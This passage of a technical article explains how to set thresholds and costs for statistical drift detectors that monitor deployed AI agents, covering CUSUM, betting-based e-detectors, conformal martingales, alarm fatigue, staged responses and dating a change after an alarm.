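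|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

In a single dialogue, one well-timed test can reliably detect a drop in accuracy only if it falls from 80% to about 56% or lower. If the detector tests after every turn, accuracy must fall to about 30%. Pooling dialogues helps because their chance errors partly cancel. With 18 dialogues, the noise shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2, while a drop that affects all of them stays the same size.

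A drop that affects only one dialogue is too small to detect in the pooled accuracy. If one dialogue in 18 fails completely, from 80% to zero, pooled accuracy falls by 0.044, which is below the limit for even a single look. Pooling also relies on errors being independent, so that they partly cancel. If all 18 dialogues use the same search tool and it slows down for an afternoon, they may all fail at once, and the pooled average is much noisier than the formula implies.

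Pooling also leaves fewer normal samples for estimating the false-alarm rate. Şenol had 12 normal dialogues per model, which make only two groups of six. If no alarms occur, the upper limit on the false-alarm probability is 22% with 12 separate dialogues but 78% with two groups. Şenol tested the pooled detector on two models. It detected all three kinds of scheduled change, but it also raised an alarm on one of the four normal groups. An operator who pools six dialogues at a time needs 59 normal groups, or 354 dialogues, to show that false alarms occur in fewer than 5% of groups.

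### A threshold from a fair bet

Setting a threshold for an e-detector requires neither simulation nor a known distribution. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) built e-detectors from bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

A gambler bets that the refund agent's calls now fail more than 2% of the time. Each failed call multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5, and each successful call multiplies it by about 0.99. At a failure rate of 2%, these multipliers average exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. At 3% the average is above 1, and the money tends to grow. The gambler's wealth therefore measures the evidence for a change. The multipliers are the likelihood ratios from the CUSUM example, so CUSUM is also a betting scheme.

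The betting form also works when the operator cannot write down a likelihood, as long as she has a score with a known baseline average. The *return* $r_t$ is the score of observation $t$ minus that average, and the *bet* $\lambda_t$ sets how much of the wealth is at stake. Each observation multiplies the wealth by $1 + \lambda_t r_t$. She must choose the bet before she sees the observation and keep it small enough that wealth never becomes negative. For the refund agent, a bet of 0.51 on "failure minus 0.02" reproduces the multipliers 1.5 and 0.99.

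Statisticians call such a wealth process an *e-process* if it starts at 1 and, while nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the gambler decides to stop. The chance that an e-process ever reaches $1/a$ is at most $a$, by an inequality of Jean Ville from 1939 that also underlies the boundary of Chu and colleagues. But a gambler who starts on the first day may have almost nothing left when the change comes, just as a CUSUM without its reset would be far below zero. An e-detector therefore lets a new gambler join at every step with one unit of money, and tracks their total wealth:

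$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

The operator raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/a$. The average run length is then at least $1/a$, as the following argument shows. One unit of new money enters at each step, and fair bets do not change the expected total, so the expected wealth at the alarm can't exceed the expected number of steps up to the alarm. But the wealth at the alarm is at least $1/a$, so the expected number of steps must be at least $1/a$. The argument requires only that each bet be fair given everything that came before, so the observations need not be independent.

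If the gamblers never bet, their total wealth equals the number of steps. With a threshold of 1,000, the alarm then comes at exactly step 1,000, so the general bound cannot be improved.

Now suppose that a change has occurred, the bet is 0.5 and every return is 0.4. Each step multiplies wealth by 1.2, and the recursion gives $M_t = 6(1.2^t - 1)$:

| Step | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 28 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
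| Total wealth | 1.2 | 8.9 | 31 | 224 | 983 | 1,181 |

The alarm comes at step 29. With a threshold of 10,000 it would come at step 41, so making the ARL ten times as long delays the alarm by 12 steps. A single gambler who started at the first step would need 38 steps to reach 1,000.

This sum over all gamblers generalises the Shiryaev-Roberts rule. Shin and colleagues also define a CUSUM version, which follows only the richest gambler. At the same threshold, the CUSUM version never raises an alarm earlier than the sum, so they recommend the sum to anyone who cannot work out a lower threshold for CUSUM.

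One published example tracked the winning or losing margin of a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers, in each game and assumed only that it never exceeds 80 points. The baseline was any average margin of −1 or worse, and the aim was to detect a rise above +1. With a threshold of 1,000 games, or about twelve seasons, the detector raised an alarm in early 2015, after LeBron James had returned to the team in 2014. Setting the threshold required no record of typical games. An operator who can name a tolerable level, such as an average judge score of at least 0.8, can likewise set a threshold without any normal runs. She needs a record only to detect departures from the agent's usual behaviour.

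Capping the lifetime false-alarm probability instead requires all the gamblers who ever join to share one unit of starting money. Later gamblers start with less, so the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

Assuming less about the baseline also slows detection. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers a normal stream with a known mean but an unknown standard deviation. For a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, not knowing the standard deviation reduces the evidence per observation from $\delta^2/2$ to $\tfrac12\log(1+\delta^2)$. Detection therefore takes about 44% longer for a shift of one standard deviation and about two and a half times as long for a shift of two. A long record of normal behaviour can restore the lost speed, because the standard deviation can be estimated from it.

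### When the baseline average is an estimate

The proof fails if the bets are not quite fair. Suppose the operator's record covers one week, or 3,500 calls, and 2% of them failed. The standard error of that figure is 0.24 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 2.2%. If it is, the bet against 2% gains an average of 0.1% per call although nothing has changed. At 500 calls a day, that compounds to growth in expected wealth of about two-thirds per day.

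An ordinary CUSUM has the same weakness. A mean estimated from 30 observations has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations. The one-sided chart with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ should have an ARL of 938, but Siegmund's formula gives only 224 if the estimate is one standard error too low. If it is one standard error too high, the ARL is about 4,850, but the chart is slower to detect real changes. With 300 observations, these ARLs are 580 and 1,550.

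Zhou and colleagues, in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, accept this error and study how fast it shrinks. They carry the training sample of Chu and colleagues over to generative AI. Their monitor replaces the unknown baseline average with the average over a calibration set $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ of normal observations:

$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i).$$

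The function $f_t$ scores how much an observation looks like data from after the change. The monitor may choose a new function at every step, using all earlier observations in the stream, but the choice must not depend on the calibration set. Otherwise the function could fit chance patterns in those few observations, and the bet would no longer be approximately fair. Zhou and colleagues proved that the ARL is at least $1/a$ in the limit as $m$ grows. In simulations with calibration sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 observations, the ARL fell below the target only with 10 observations and a target of 10,000. Small errors in the baseline compound with every bet, so a longer target ARL needs a larger calibration set.

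Because $f_t$ can change, the operator doesn't need to know what kind of change to look for. The monitor estimates when the stream changed, trains a simple classifier to tell observations before that time from observations after it, and uses the classifier's output as the next score. One version trains the classifier on embeddings. Another uses a language model to generate yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere, and trains the classifier on the answers. A combined version averages the two detectors.

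The researchers compared these adaptive monitors with monitors that used one fixed score throughout. Every monitor had a calibration set of 30.

| Stream | Change | Fastest monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share that mention atmosphere rises from 52% to 88% | Questions |
| Bird photographs | Share with a yellow bill rises from 17% to 64%, or with a white crown from 30% to 95% | Combined |
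| Doctors' edits to notes by an AI scribe | The supplier updates the scribe's model | Combined and embeddings |

In the restaurant reviews, the question-based monitor was only slightly slower than one given the true difference between old and new reviews. A fixed monitor aimed at atmosphere did much worse. The direction it tracked was the embedding of a sentence describing the expected change, and this matched the real change poorly.

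The scribe drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, and the data came from its rheumatology department. The supplier had announced only the date of the update. All the adaptive monitors detected the update much faster than the fixed ones. The questions were slower than embeddings here because the update changed the notes in many ways at once, but the hospital's AI team found the questions more useful. In one stream, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical material fell from 93% to 60%. The language-model calls for a stream of 250 notes typically cost about $14.

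The operator needs 60 to 105 normal observations in total. The calibration set takes 30. She must also be nearly certain that the first 30 observations of each stream, or the first 75 for the scribe, are normal, since the monitors placed no bets during that period.

The theorem also requires independent observations. In the experiments, the researchers drew each stream at random from pools of reviews, photographs or notes, which removes any dependence between neighbouring observations. An agent that remembers its previous run would not produce independent observations. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so the evidence that 30 is enough comes from simulations and from streams of reviews and photographs without a change. Question-based monitors, like judges, could also raise a false alarm because of a silent update to the model that answers the questions.

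### Betting on ranks

*Conformal test martingales* use ranks, so they don't need an estimate of the average. For each new observation, the monitor computes a p-value, roughly the share of observations so far that look at least as unusual. If the stream is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data. The monitor bets against this pattern, for instance by betting that small p-values will come too often. If the stream is exchangeable, these bets are exactly fair for a record of any length.

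In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vovk, Petej and colleagues proposed using the wealth to decide when to retrain a model. On wine-quality data, the wealth began to climb soon after the change and reached about $10^{70}$. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents nonconform, a software package with three betting strategies of this kind. The paper recommends them for detecting a change in the process as a whole, and ordinary conformal tests for finding single odd observations.

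The standard version adds every new observation to the comparison set. After a change, the set fills up with changed observations, and later ones no longer look unusual. The problem is worst when the change comes early. Keeping the comparison set fixed prevents this, but the ranks are no longer independent, because each one compares a new observation with the same few old observations.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, worked out this dependence exactly. A calibration set of $n$ values divides the number line into $n+1$ slots. If nothing has changed, the probability that observation $t$ falls into slot $j$, given where the earlier ones fell, is

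$$\frac{1 + N_{t-1,j}}{n + t},$$

where $N_{t-1,j}$ is the number of earlier stream observations in that slot. With four calibration values there are five slots, each with a probability of 1/5. If the first observation lands in the top slot, the chance that the second lands there too rises to 2/6, because the first landing suggests that the top slot is wide. A monitor that bets against these probabilities has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most $a$ for a calibration set of any size.

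Kuang and Xia tested the method on a stream of corrupted photographs, using an image classifier's uncertainty as the score. They compared it with the standard conformal martingale and with an earlier fixed-set method that adds a safety margin for calibration error. The table shows how many images it took each monitor to detect 80% of the corruptions, with false alarms capped at 5%.

| Calibration images | Exact ranks | Standard martingale | Safety margin |
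|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | Not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

The corruption began with the first image, which is the hardest case for the standard martingale. The bettor must also choose which kind of change to bet on. Bets on higher or lower ranks almost never detected a change in spread, while bets on extreme ranks nearly always did. Splitting the money equally between the two kinds of bet covered both cases with little loss of performance.

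Better betting cannot make up for a small calibration set. Suppose a monitor caps the lifetime false-alarm probability at 5% for every possible baseline. Kuang and Xia proved that its chance of *ever* detecting a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations in a normal mean is at most

$$\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\delta - 1.645),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With 30 calibration runs and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, that is 39%, even if the monitor runs forever. With 300 runs it is 99.6%. An endless stream eventually reveals the present distribution in full, but it adds nothing to the 30 observations of the old one. An operator who accepts a finite average run length doesn't face this ceiling, since her monitor will eventually alarm anyway.

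The 5% cap is an average over possible calibration sets, so an operator with an unrepresentative set may run a higher risk. Kuang and Xia showed that no method can remove this uncertainty completely. A monitor that held the cap for every calibration set, whatever the distribution, would have at most a 5% chance of detecting any change.

### Changes that do harm

A conformal test martingale can raise an alarm for any change in the distribution of its scores, including changes that don't matter. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, demonstrated this for a question-answering service that returns a set of possible answers and records a miss when the set omits the correct one. They altered the scores in three ways that left every miss unchanged. The martingale alarmed on 14%, 96% and 97% of streams, while a monitor that counted only misses alarmed on 0.3%. The martingale's alarms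 would be useful to an operator who wants to know about every silent update, but not to one who cares only about misses.

Dubey and Huo also handle a small calibration set without relying on a large-sample limit. With 100 labelled questions and a target miss rate of 10%, they set the service's score cut-off at the 91st of the 100 sorted scores. The miss rate is then just under 10% on average over possible calibration sets, but it may be higher for a particular set. They therefore compute a 98.75% upper confidence bound on the miss rate, here 17.5%, and the monitor bets that the miss rate exceeds this allowance. The lifetime false-alarm probability is at most the chance that the allowance is too low plus the chance that fair bets reach the threshold. The trade-off is that the monitor is designed not to raise an alarm if the miss rate rises from 10% to 17%. With 1,000 labelled questions, the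 allowance shrinks to about 12%.

The same method would fix the refund operator's unfair bet. With a week's record, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 2.4%. If she bets against 2.4% instead of 2%, each day at a 3% failure rate provides 0.36 units of evidence instead of 1.1, so detection takes roughly three times as long. A longer record of normal behaviour would remove most of the added delay.

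Counting misses requires correct answers, which may arrive late or never. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict from the input how large the main model's error will be. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off on the predicted error that separates likely large errors from small ones. In production, the monitor tracks the share of inputs whose predicted error is above the cut-off. It raises an alarm when that share, after corrections for false flags and sampling error, exceeds the original rate of large errors by more than a set tolerance.

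The second model can be quite inaccurate, because it only has to rank inputs. In tests on housing, bicycle-hire, credit and health data, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. Amoukou and colleagues still found cut-offs that caught 40% to 90% of the large errors, with fewer than 20% of the flags being wrong. The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that low-error inputs do not receive more false flags in production than they did in the labelled data. The researchers found only small violations of this assumption.

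This method works when the mix of user requests changes, such as a surge in a type of request the agent has always handled badly. It would not help with the refund agent's new model, because the customers' requests stay the same. The second model, which was trained on the old model's errors, would keep flagging the same share of requests while the failure rate rises from 2% to 3%.

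## How to decide how many false alarms to accept

To choose the average run length that sets the threshold, an operator needs to know the consequences of a false alarm. When the refund agent's monitor raises a false alarm, an engineer spends a morning in the logs and finds nothing. If the engineer pauses the agent while investigating, staff have to process refunds by hand. If the engineer blames the latest release, they may roll back a healthy system and lose whatever the release had improved. Li counts such a rollback as one of two expensive mistakes after an alarm about judge scores; the other is dismissing a real fault as "just the judge". False alarms also make people slower to believe the next alarm.

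Quality engineers have long put prices on false alarms and undetected shifts. The model in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) includes the time lost to a false alarm and the cost of searching for a cause when there is none. *Control charts* counts wasted product, lower reliability and possible contractual consequences as costs of an undetected shift per unit of time, and recommends getting the estimates from the people who run and manage the process.

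### The threshold that costs least

Let $c_f$ be the cost of a false alarm, $\nu$ the average number of changes per step, and $c_d$ the loss from each step that a change goes undetected. The average cost per step is then

$$\text{cost} = \frac{c_f}{\text{ARL}} + \nu \, c_d \times \text{delay}.$$

The formula assumes that the operator restarts the chart after every alarm, real or false, which *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) calls a multi-cyclic procedure. It also assumes that the loss stops at the alarm.

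For a chart with $k = 0.5$ and a shift of one standard deviation, Siegmund's approximation gives a delay of about $2\log(\text{ARL}/2) - 2$ steps. If the operator lengthens the ARL by one step, she saves about $c_f/\text{ARL}^2$ on false alarms and loses about $2\nu c_d/\text{ARL}$ through later detection. The total cost is lowest where the two are equal:

$$\text{ARL} = \frac{c_f}{2\,\nu\, c_d}.$$

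Suppose a false alarm costs $500, changes occur once every 10,000 steps on average, and each step of undetected change costs $20. The best average run length (ARL) between false alarms is 500 / (2 × 0.0001 × 20) = 125,000 steps. The threshold is then about 9.9 and the average delay about 20 steps. If a false alarm costs only $50, the best ARL is 12,500 steps, with a threshold of 7.6 and an average delay of 15.5 steps.

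The next table shows what other choices would cost per 10,000 steps when a false alarm costs $500.

| ARL | Threshold | Delay | False alarms | Undetected change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 938 | 5.0 | 10.3 | $5,330 | $207 | $5,537 |
| 12,500 | 7.6 | 15.5 | $400 | $310 | $710 |
| 125,000 | 9.9 | 20.1 | $40 | $402 | $442 |
| 1,250,000 | 12.2 | 24.7 | $4 | $494 | $498 |

The textbook threshold of 5 costs more than twelve times as much as the best one. At the best ARL, delay costs ten times as much as false alarms. An operator who raised the threshold only until the two costs were roughly equal would stop near an ARL of 12,500 and pay 60% too much, because raising it further would still reduce the cost of false alarms by more than it increased the cost of delay.

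For other kinds of change, the best ARL is about $c_f I/(\nu c_d)$, where $I$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence per observation. For the refund agent's daily counts, $I$ is 1.1 once the failure rate is 3%. Suppose a false alarm costs $300 of an engineer's time ($c_f$), the five extra failures a day cost $100 a day in staff time ($c_d$), and something breaks every 500 days ($1/\nu$). The best ARL is then 300 × 1.1 × 500 / 100 = 1,650 days. The threshold of 5.7 is close to optimal, because it guarantees an ARL of 300 days but actually gives about 1,500.

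Economists of quality control use a longer formula, published by Lorenzen and Vance in 1986, that also includes sampling, repairs and lost production. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017), in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts*, showed that it is wrong for charts that carry information from one observation to the next. In their tests on EWMA charts, the formula missed the true cost by up to 20%, and the error generally grew with the length of the chart's memory. They recommend simulation instead, and found 10,000 cycles accurate enough. The short formula above has a similar flaw because it uses worst-case delays, but the error is less than one step for a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and rare changes.

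### When the inputs are guesses

Few operators know how often their agent changes, but a rough estimate is good enough because the detection delay depends on the logarithm of the ARL. Suppose an operator has seen two changes in 20,000 steps. Her best estimate is one per 10,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 3.6 per 10,000. The best ARL could therefore be anywhere from 35,000 to about a million. Across that range, the threshold rises only from 8.6 to 12.0 and the delay from 17.5 to 24 steps.

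In the table, an ARL ten times too short raises the total cost by 61%, while one ten times too long raises it by 13%. An operator who is unsure of her costs should therefore choose the higher threshold, which gives the longer ARL.

This advice depends on guessing the size of the shift correctly. If the real shift is half a standard deviation, the chart with a threshold of 9.9 needs 122 steps to detect it, compared with 38 at a threshold of 5. With the allowance halved to suit such shifts, the best ARL falls to 31,250 because each observation provides a quarter of the evidence. The delay at that ARL is about 58 steps.

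The loss may also grow while nobody notices, for instance if customers tell each other about a fault that overpays them. Halme and Koivunen describe a solution by H. Vincent Poor for a loss that grows by a factor $\beta$ at each step. The operator adds $\log\beta$ to each log-likelihood score and otherwise runs an ordinary CUSUM, which then has the smallest worst-case expected loss for its ARL. If the loss grows by 5% a step, she adds 0.049. For a shift of one standard deviation, this is equivalent to cutting the allowance from 0.5 to 0.45.

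### How many alarms are real

With one change per 10,000 steps and an ARL of 938, the operator gets almost eleven false alarms for every real one, so only about 9% of alarms are real. This is an example of the base-rate effect, in which even infrequent false alarms can outnumber real changes when those changes are rare. At an ARL of 125,000, about 93% of alarms are real.

The share of alarms that are real also falls when the system improves. Michel Baudin points out in *True And False Alarms in Quality Control* (2024) that a factory which removes the causes of its disruptions gets fewer real alarms but just as many false ones, and people eventually stop believing the chart. If changes to the agent became ten times rarer and the operator left the ARL at 125,000, the share would drop from 93% to 56%.

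If she recalculates the best ARL, it grows to 1,250,000 and the share returns to 93%. At the best ARL, the share is always

$$\frac{c_f}{c_f + 2c_d},$$

because the change rate cancels out. With $500 false alarms and a loss of $20 a step, that is 500/540. With $50 false alarms it is 50/90, or 56%, so an operator with a cheap way to check alarms should expect nearly half of them to be false. A low share of real alarms is a sign of a bad threshold only if each false alarm is expensive.

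Shiryaev's detector from the 1960s tracks the probability that a change has already happened. The operator supplies an assumed change rate, and Bayes' rule updates the probability after each observation. The best rule is to raise an alarm when the probability reaches a fixed level. As Halme and Koivunen explain, the detector minimises the probability of a false alarm plus a fixed penalty for each step of delay. At a level of 93%, the chance that the alarm comes before the change is at most 7% if the assumed change rate is right.

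### Two thousand charts

A company with 200 agents and ten measurements on each runs 2,000 charts. If each chart has an ARL of 938, the company gets about two false alarms per step. To get only one per 938 steps across the whole fleet, it would need an ARL of almost 1.9 million on each chart. This means raising the threshold from 5 to 12.6, which increases the average delay from 10 steps to 25. Each tenfold increase in the number of charts adds 2.3 to the threshold and 4.6 steps to the delay.

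Whether the company should make this correction depends on how many changes there are to find. If each of the 2,000 streams has its own changes, at one per 10,000 steps, real alarms increase in proportion to false ones, so the best threshold stays at 9.9. The fleet then has a false alarm every 62 steps and a real one every five, and the only new question is whether the company has enough people to answer them. But if the ten measurements all come from one agent, and a change shows up in only one of them, the agent's ten charts produce ten times as many false alarms per change. The company then has to raise each chart's ARL to 1,250,000, which increases the delay from 20 steps to about 25.

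If the detector has a finite ARL, no correction can guarantee that at most, say, 5% of the streams in every report will be false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) give a short proof in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*. Suppose that no stream ever changes and the operator waits for the first alarm. With a finite ARL, an alarm eventually comes, and every stream reported is a false discovery. They therefore allow the error to grow with time, and cap the ratio of the *false discovery rate* (the expected share of false entries among the streams reported) to the expected length of monitoring. To keep the rate below 5% over 400 steps, the operator sets this cap at 0.05/400, or 1 in 8,000.

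One study compared three rules on 100 simulated streams, computing a Shiryaev-Roberts statistic for each stream. Either 10 or 50 of the streams shifted by half a standard deviation after 100 steps. Two of the rules were *Bonferroni*, which multiplies the single-stream threshold by the number of streams, and *Benjamini-Hochberg*, which divides the Bonferroni threshold by $r$ if at least $r$ streams exceed the resulting lower threshold. Benjamini-Hochberg therefore makes changes easier to report when several streams change together.

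| Rule | Threshold | Chance of any false alarm in 400 steps with no change | Steps to find 80% of 10 changed streams | Steps to find 80% of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8,000 | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Bonferroni | 800,000 | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 800,000/$r$ | 3% | 85 | 77 |

Bonferroni adds more than 40 steps to the delay. When half the streams change, Benjamini-Hochberg adds only nine, with the same chance of a false alarm when nothing changes. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a fleet in which many agents use the same supplier's model and are likely to break on the same day. But its guarantee is weaker, because it limits the share of false entries in the report, while Bonferroni limits their expected number.

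If the operator only needs to know that *something* has changed, she can combine the evidence from all the streams. In one method that Halme and Koivunen describe, she runs a CUSUM on each stream and raises an alarm when the total of the sums passes a threshold. If the change affects every stream, a plain average also works, as with Şenol's pooled dialogues. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in each of 200 independent streams shifts their average by 1.4 of its own standard deviations. The best method depends on how many streams change. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations with 100 streams, methods that discount weak evidence were fastest when one stream changed, while a method that shrinks all the estimated shifts towards zero did better as the change spread to more streams.

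Shiryaev's probability needs no correction for the number of streams. According to Halme and Koivunen, the operator can use the same probability level for every stream and still control the false discovery rate, averaged over the assumed dates of change. That control depends on the assumption about when changes occur. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested two Bayesian procedures based on the assumption that half the streams would change, after 100 steps on average. The target was a false report in 5% of runs, but when no stream changed, one procedure gave a false report in 95% of runs and the other in 3%. An operator with only a vague idea of the change rate is safer with Benjamini-Hochberg.

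### What people do with too many alarms

The cost formula counts each false alarm separately, so it leaves out the possibility that repeated false alarms lead people to stop responding. Hospitals and computer security teams have worried about this for years.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted the alerts at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. Between 2018 and 2022, its network monitor produced 115 million alerts, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day, for a security team of nine. About 0.01% were connected to a successful attack, 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", meaning that the alert was correct but the event had a legitimate explanation. The monitor missed four of the eleven successful attacks in the period.

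Benign triggers may explain why security staff disagree about false positives. In a 2019 interview study that Yang and colleagues cite, 18 security workers complained about the number of alerts but not about false positives. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 20 more for *99% False Positives*, and a common view was that most so-called false positives are really benign triggers. Agent monitors will produce many of these too, for example after a harmless model update. A higher threshold won't remove such alarms, but the operator can measure only harm, or record planned updates to dismiss the alarms quickly.

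Hospital monitors have similar problems. Adult intensive care units produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% need no intervention, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. Researchers filmed 551 hours of care in one children's hospital and counted 11,745 alarms, only 50 of which called for action, as Becker's Hospital Review reported. PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that the average response time in that study was more than ten minutes. Nurses in a general paediatric unit did not respond to 67% of alarms, according to Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019).

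Nurses who respond slowly to harmless alarms may still respond quickly to serious ones. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that its researchers found an average response time of less than a minute for alarms that mattered. The nurses may well have used other information, such as the patient's condition, to decide which alarms could wait. But this sorting sometimes fails. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who noticed a sudden fall in a patient's blood pressure too late because someone had silenced the alarm.

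The best recent figures on agents concern permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks its user to approve a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but Anthropic also ran tests with dangerous commands. According to a summary by Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier, and approving a command is a quicker and more routine decision than investigating a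 drift alarm. Even so, the results suggest that an operator can't count on a person's full attention after dozens of requests.

Inattentive reviewers can cancel the benefit of a low threshold. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a real alarm, the chart restarts and takes about as long to alarm again. With an ARL of 938, each alarm takes 10.3 steps. A reviewer who recognises only 13.6% of real alarms would need more than seven on average, for an effective delay of 76 steps. A chart with an ARL of 125,000 takes 20 steps, and its reviewer sees so few false alarms that there is more reason to take every alarm seriously. The low threshold gives faster detection only if reviewers recognise more than about half of the real alarms.

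### A cheap first response

The operator can start with a less expensive inspection instead of the full investigation assumed so far. *A quickest detection problem with false negatives* (2022) models this choice. The operator can either pay for an inspection, which may miss a real change, or declare a change without inspecting and incur a penalty if that is wrong. The classical detection problem is the special case in which inspections are too expensive to use.

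Suppose the refund agent's operator has a set of test requests with known answers that costs $5 to run. An alarm triggers the tests, and an engineer starts a $500 investigation only if they fail. If the tests fail 5% of the time when the agent hasn't changed, a false alarm costs 5 + 0.05 × 500 = $30 on average. The table uses the earlier change rate of one per 10,000 steps and loss of $20 a step, and assumes that the tests never miss a real change.

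| First response | Average cost of a false alarm | Best ARL | Threshold | Delay | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full investigation | $500 | 125,000 | 9.9 | 20.1 | 93% |
| Tests that fail by mistake 5% of the time | $30 | 7,500 | 7.1 | 14.5 | 43% |
| Tests that never fail by mistake | $5 | 1,250 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 11% |

With the imperfect tests, the operator detects changes more than five steps sooner, and her total cost falls by about a quarter. More than half of the alarms are now false, but the tests dismiss nearly all of those, so about 94% of the alarms that reach an engineer are real. If the tests take six steps to run, however, the time saved is lost.

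The tests' mistakes add more to the average cost of a false alarm than their price does. Cutting the price from $5 to zero would lower that average from $30 to $25, while eliminating the mistakes would lower it to $5. This is a good reason to build the first response from deterministic checks, which wrongly flagged none of the 63 correct episodes in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. A rolling z-test would be a poor choice because it gave false alarms on most of Li's unchanged streams.

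The operator can attach several responses to one chart, each with its own threshold:

- **Log.** At a threshold of 2, the sum crosses by chance about every 39 steps. That is often enough to be a nuisance to a person, but not to a program that saves full prompts and tool replies for later diagnosis.
- **Sample for review.** At a threshold between 5 and 7, a strong judge or a set of tests examines recent runs.
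- **Restrict.** Staff approve any refund above a certain amount while the agent continues with small ones.
- **Halt.** The agent stops, and staff handle every refund.

The formula for the best ARL also works for restricting and halting, if $c_d$ is the part of the loss that each response prevents. Suppose restricting the agent costs $50 when nothing is wrong and prevents $15 of the $20 loss per step. Its best ARL is about 16,700, with a threshold of 7.9 and a delay of 16 steps. A false halt costs $2,000, and halting prevents only the remaining $5, so its best ARL is two million, with a threshold of 12.6 and a delay of 26 steps. Using both responses costs about $409 per 10,000 steps, compared with $497 for halting alone at its best threshold of 11.3. The calculation assumes that the sum keeps running after the restriction begins. If the restriction changes the measurement, for example by reducing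 the number of calls the agent makes, the operator needs a separate baseline for restricted operation.

Some organisations already respond in stages. Since 2020, the supercomputing centre's network has blocked the addresses behind some alerts without waiting for an analyst. Claude Code instead moves from automatic decisions to human ones. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking its user for approval.

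The operator can also spend more on measurement as the evidence grows. In *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, Lubenia and Banerjee (2025) run one CUSUM on two measurements, which for an agent could be scores from a cheap judge and a strong one. The operator starts with the strong judge. She switches to the cheap judge when the sum falls below zero, and returns to the strong one when the sum climbs back to zero or after a set number of cheap scores. Only the strong judge's scores can carry the sum to the alarm threshold. They proved that, compared with using the strong judge all the time, this adds at most a constant to the worst-case detection delay, however rare the operator wants false alarms to be.

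*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) studies a related detector that sometimes skips observations. It found that the operator can, for practical purposes, independently set one threshold that controls how often she measures and another that controls how often the detector gives a false alarm. She can therefore set the alarm threshold from the cost formula, then adjust the measuring threshold to fit her budget.

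Li tested a gradual version, in which the chance of calling the strong judge rises from a minimum towards 100% as the betting wealth approaches the alarm threshold. It cost 21% to 28% as much as using the strong judge on every item, but it detected changes more slowly. On the faintest drops in quality, it did no better than calling the strong judge at a fixed rate for the same money. This kind of escalation saves most when the first signs of a change are strong enough to trigger it. If the change is faint, the operator has to pay for good measurements before she has any reason to suspect a problem.

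## How to date the change after an alarm

After an alarm on day 67, the operator of the refund agent still doesn't know when the failures began to rise. She needs the date to find the cause, since a prompt edit on day 64 can't have caused a fault that began on day 61. She also needs it to decide which past refunds to recheck.

CUSUM already provides an estimate of when the change occurred. Page suggested treating the last time the sum was zero as the end of normal operation. If the operator kept a running total of the log-likelihood ratios without resets, that total would be lowest at the same moment. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) shows that the last zero is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate of the date, provided the chart uses the right baseline and size of shift.

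For the refund agent, the sum was last zero on day 60, so the estimated start is day 61, which is correct. In the hand-worked run of twelve observations, the sum was last zero after the first observation, so the estimate puts the change at the second, six observations too early. The high fourth value had raised the sum, which did not quite return to zero before the change.

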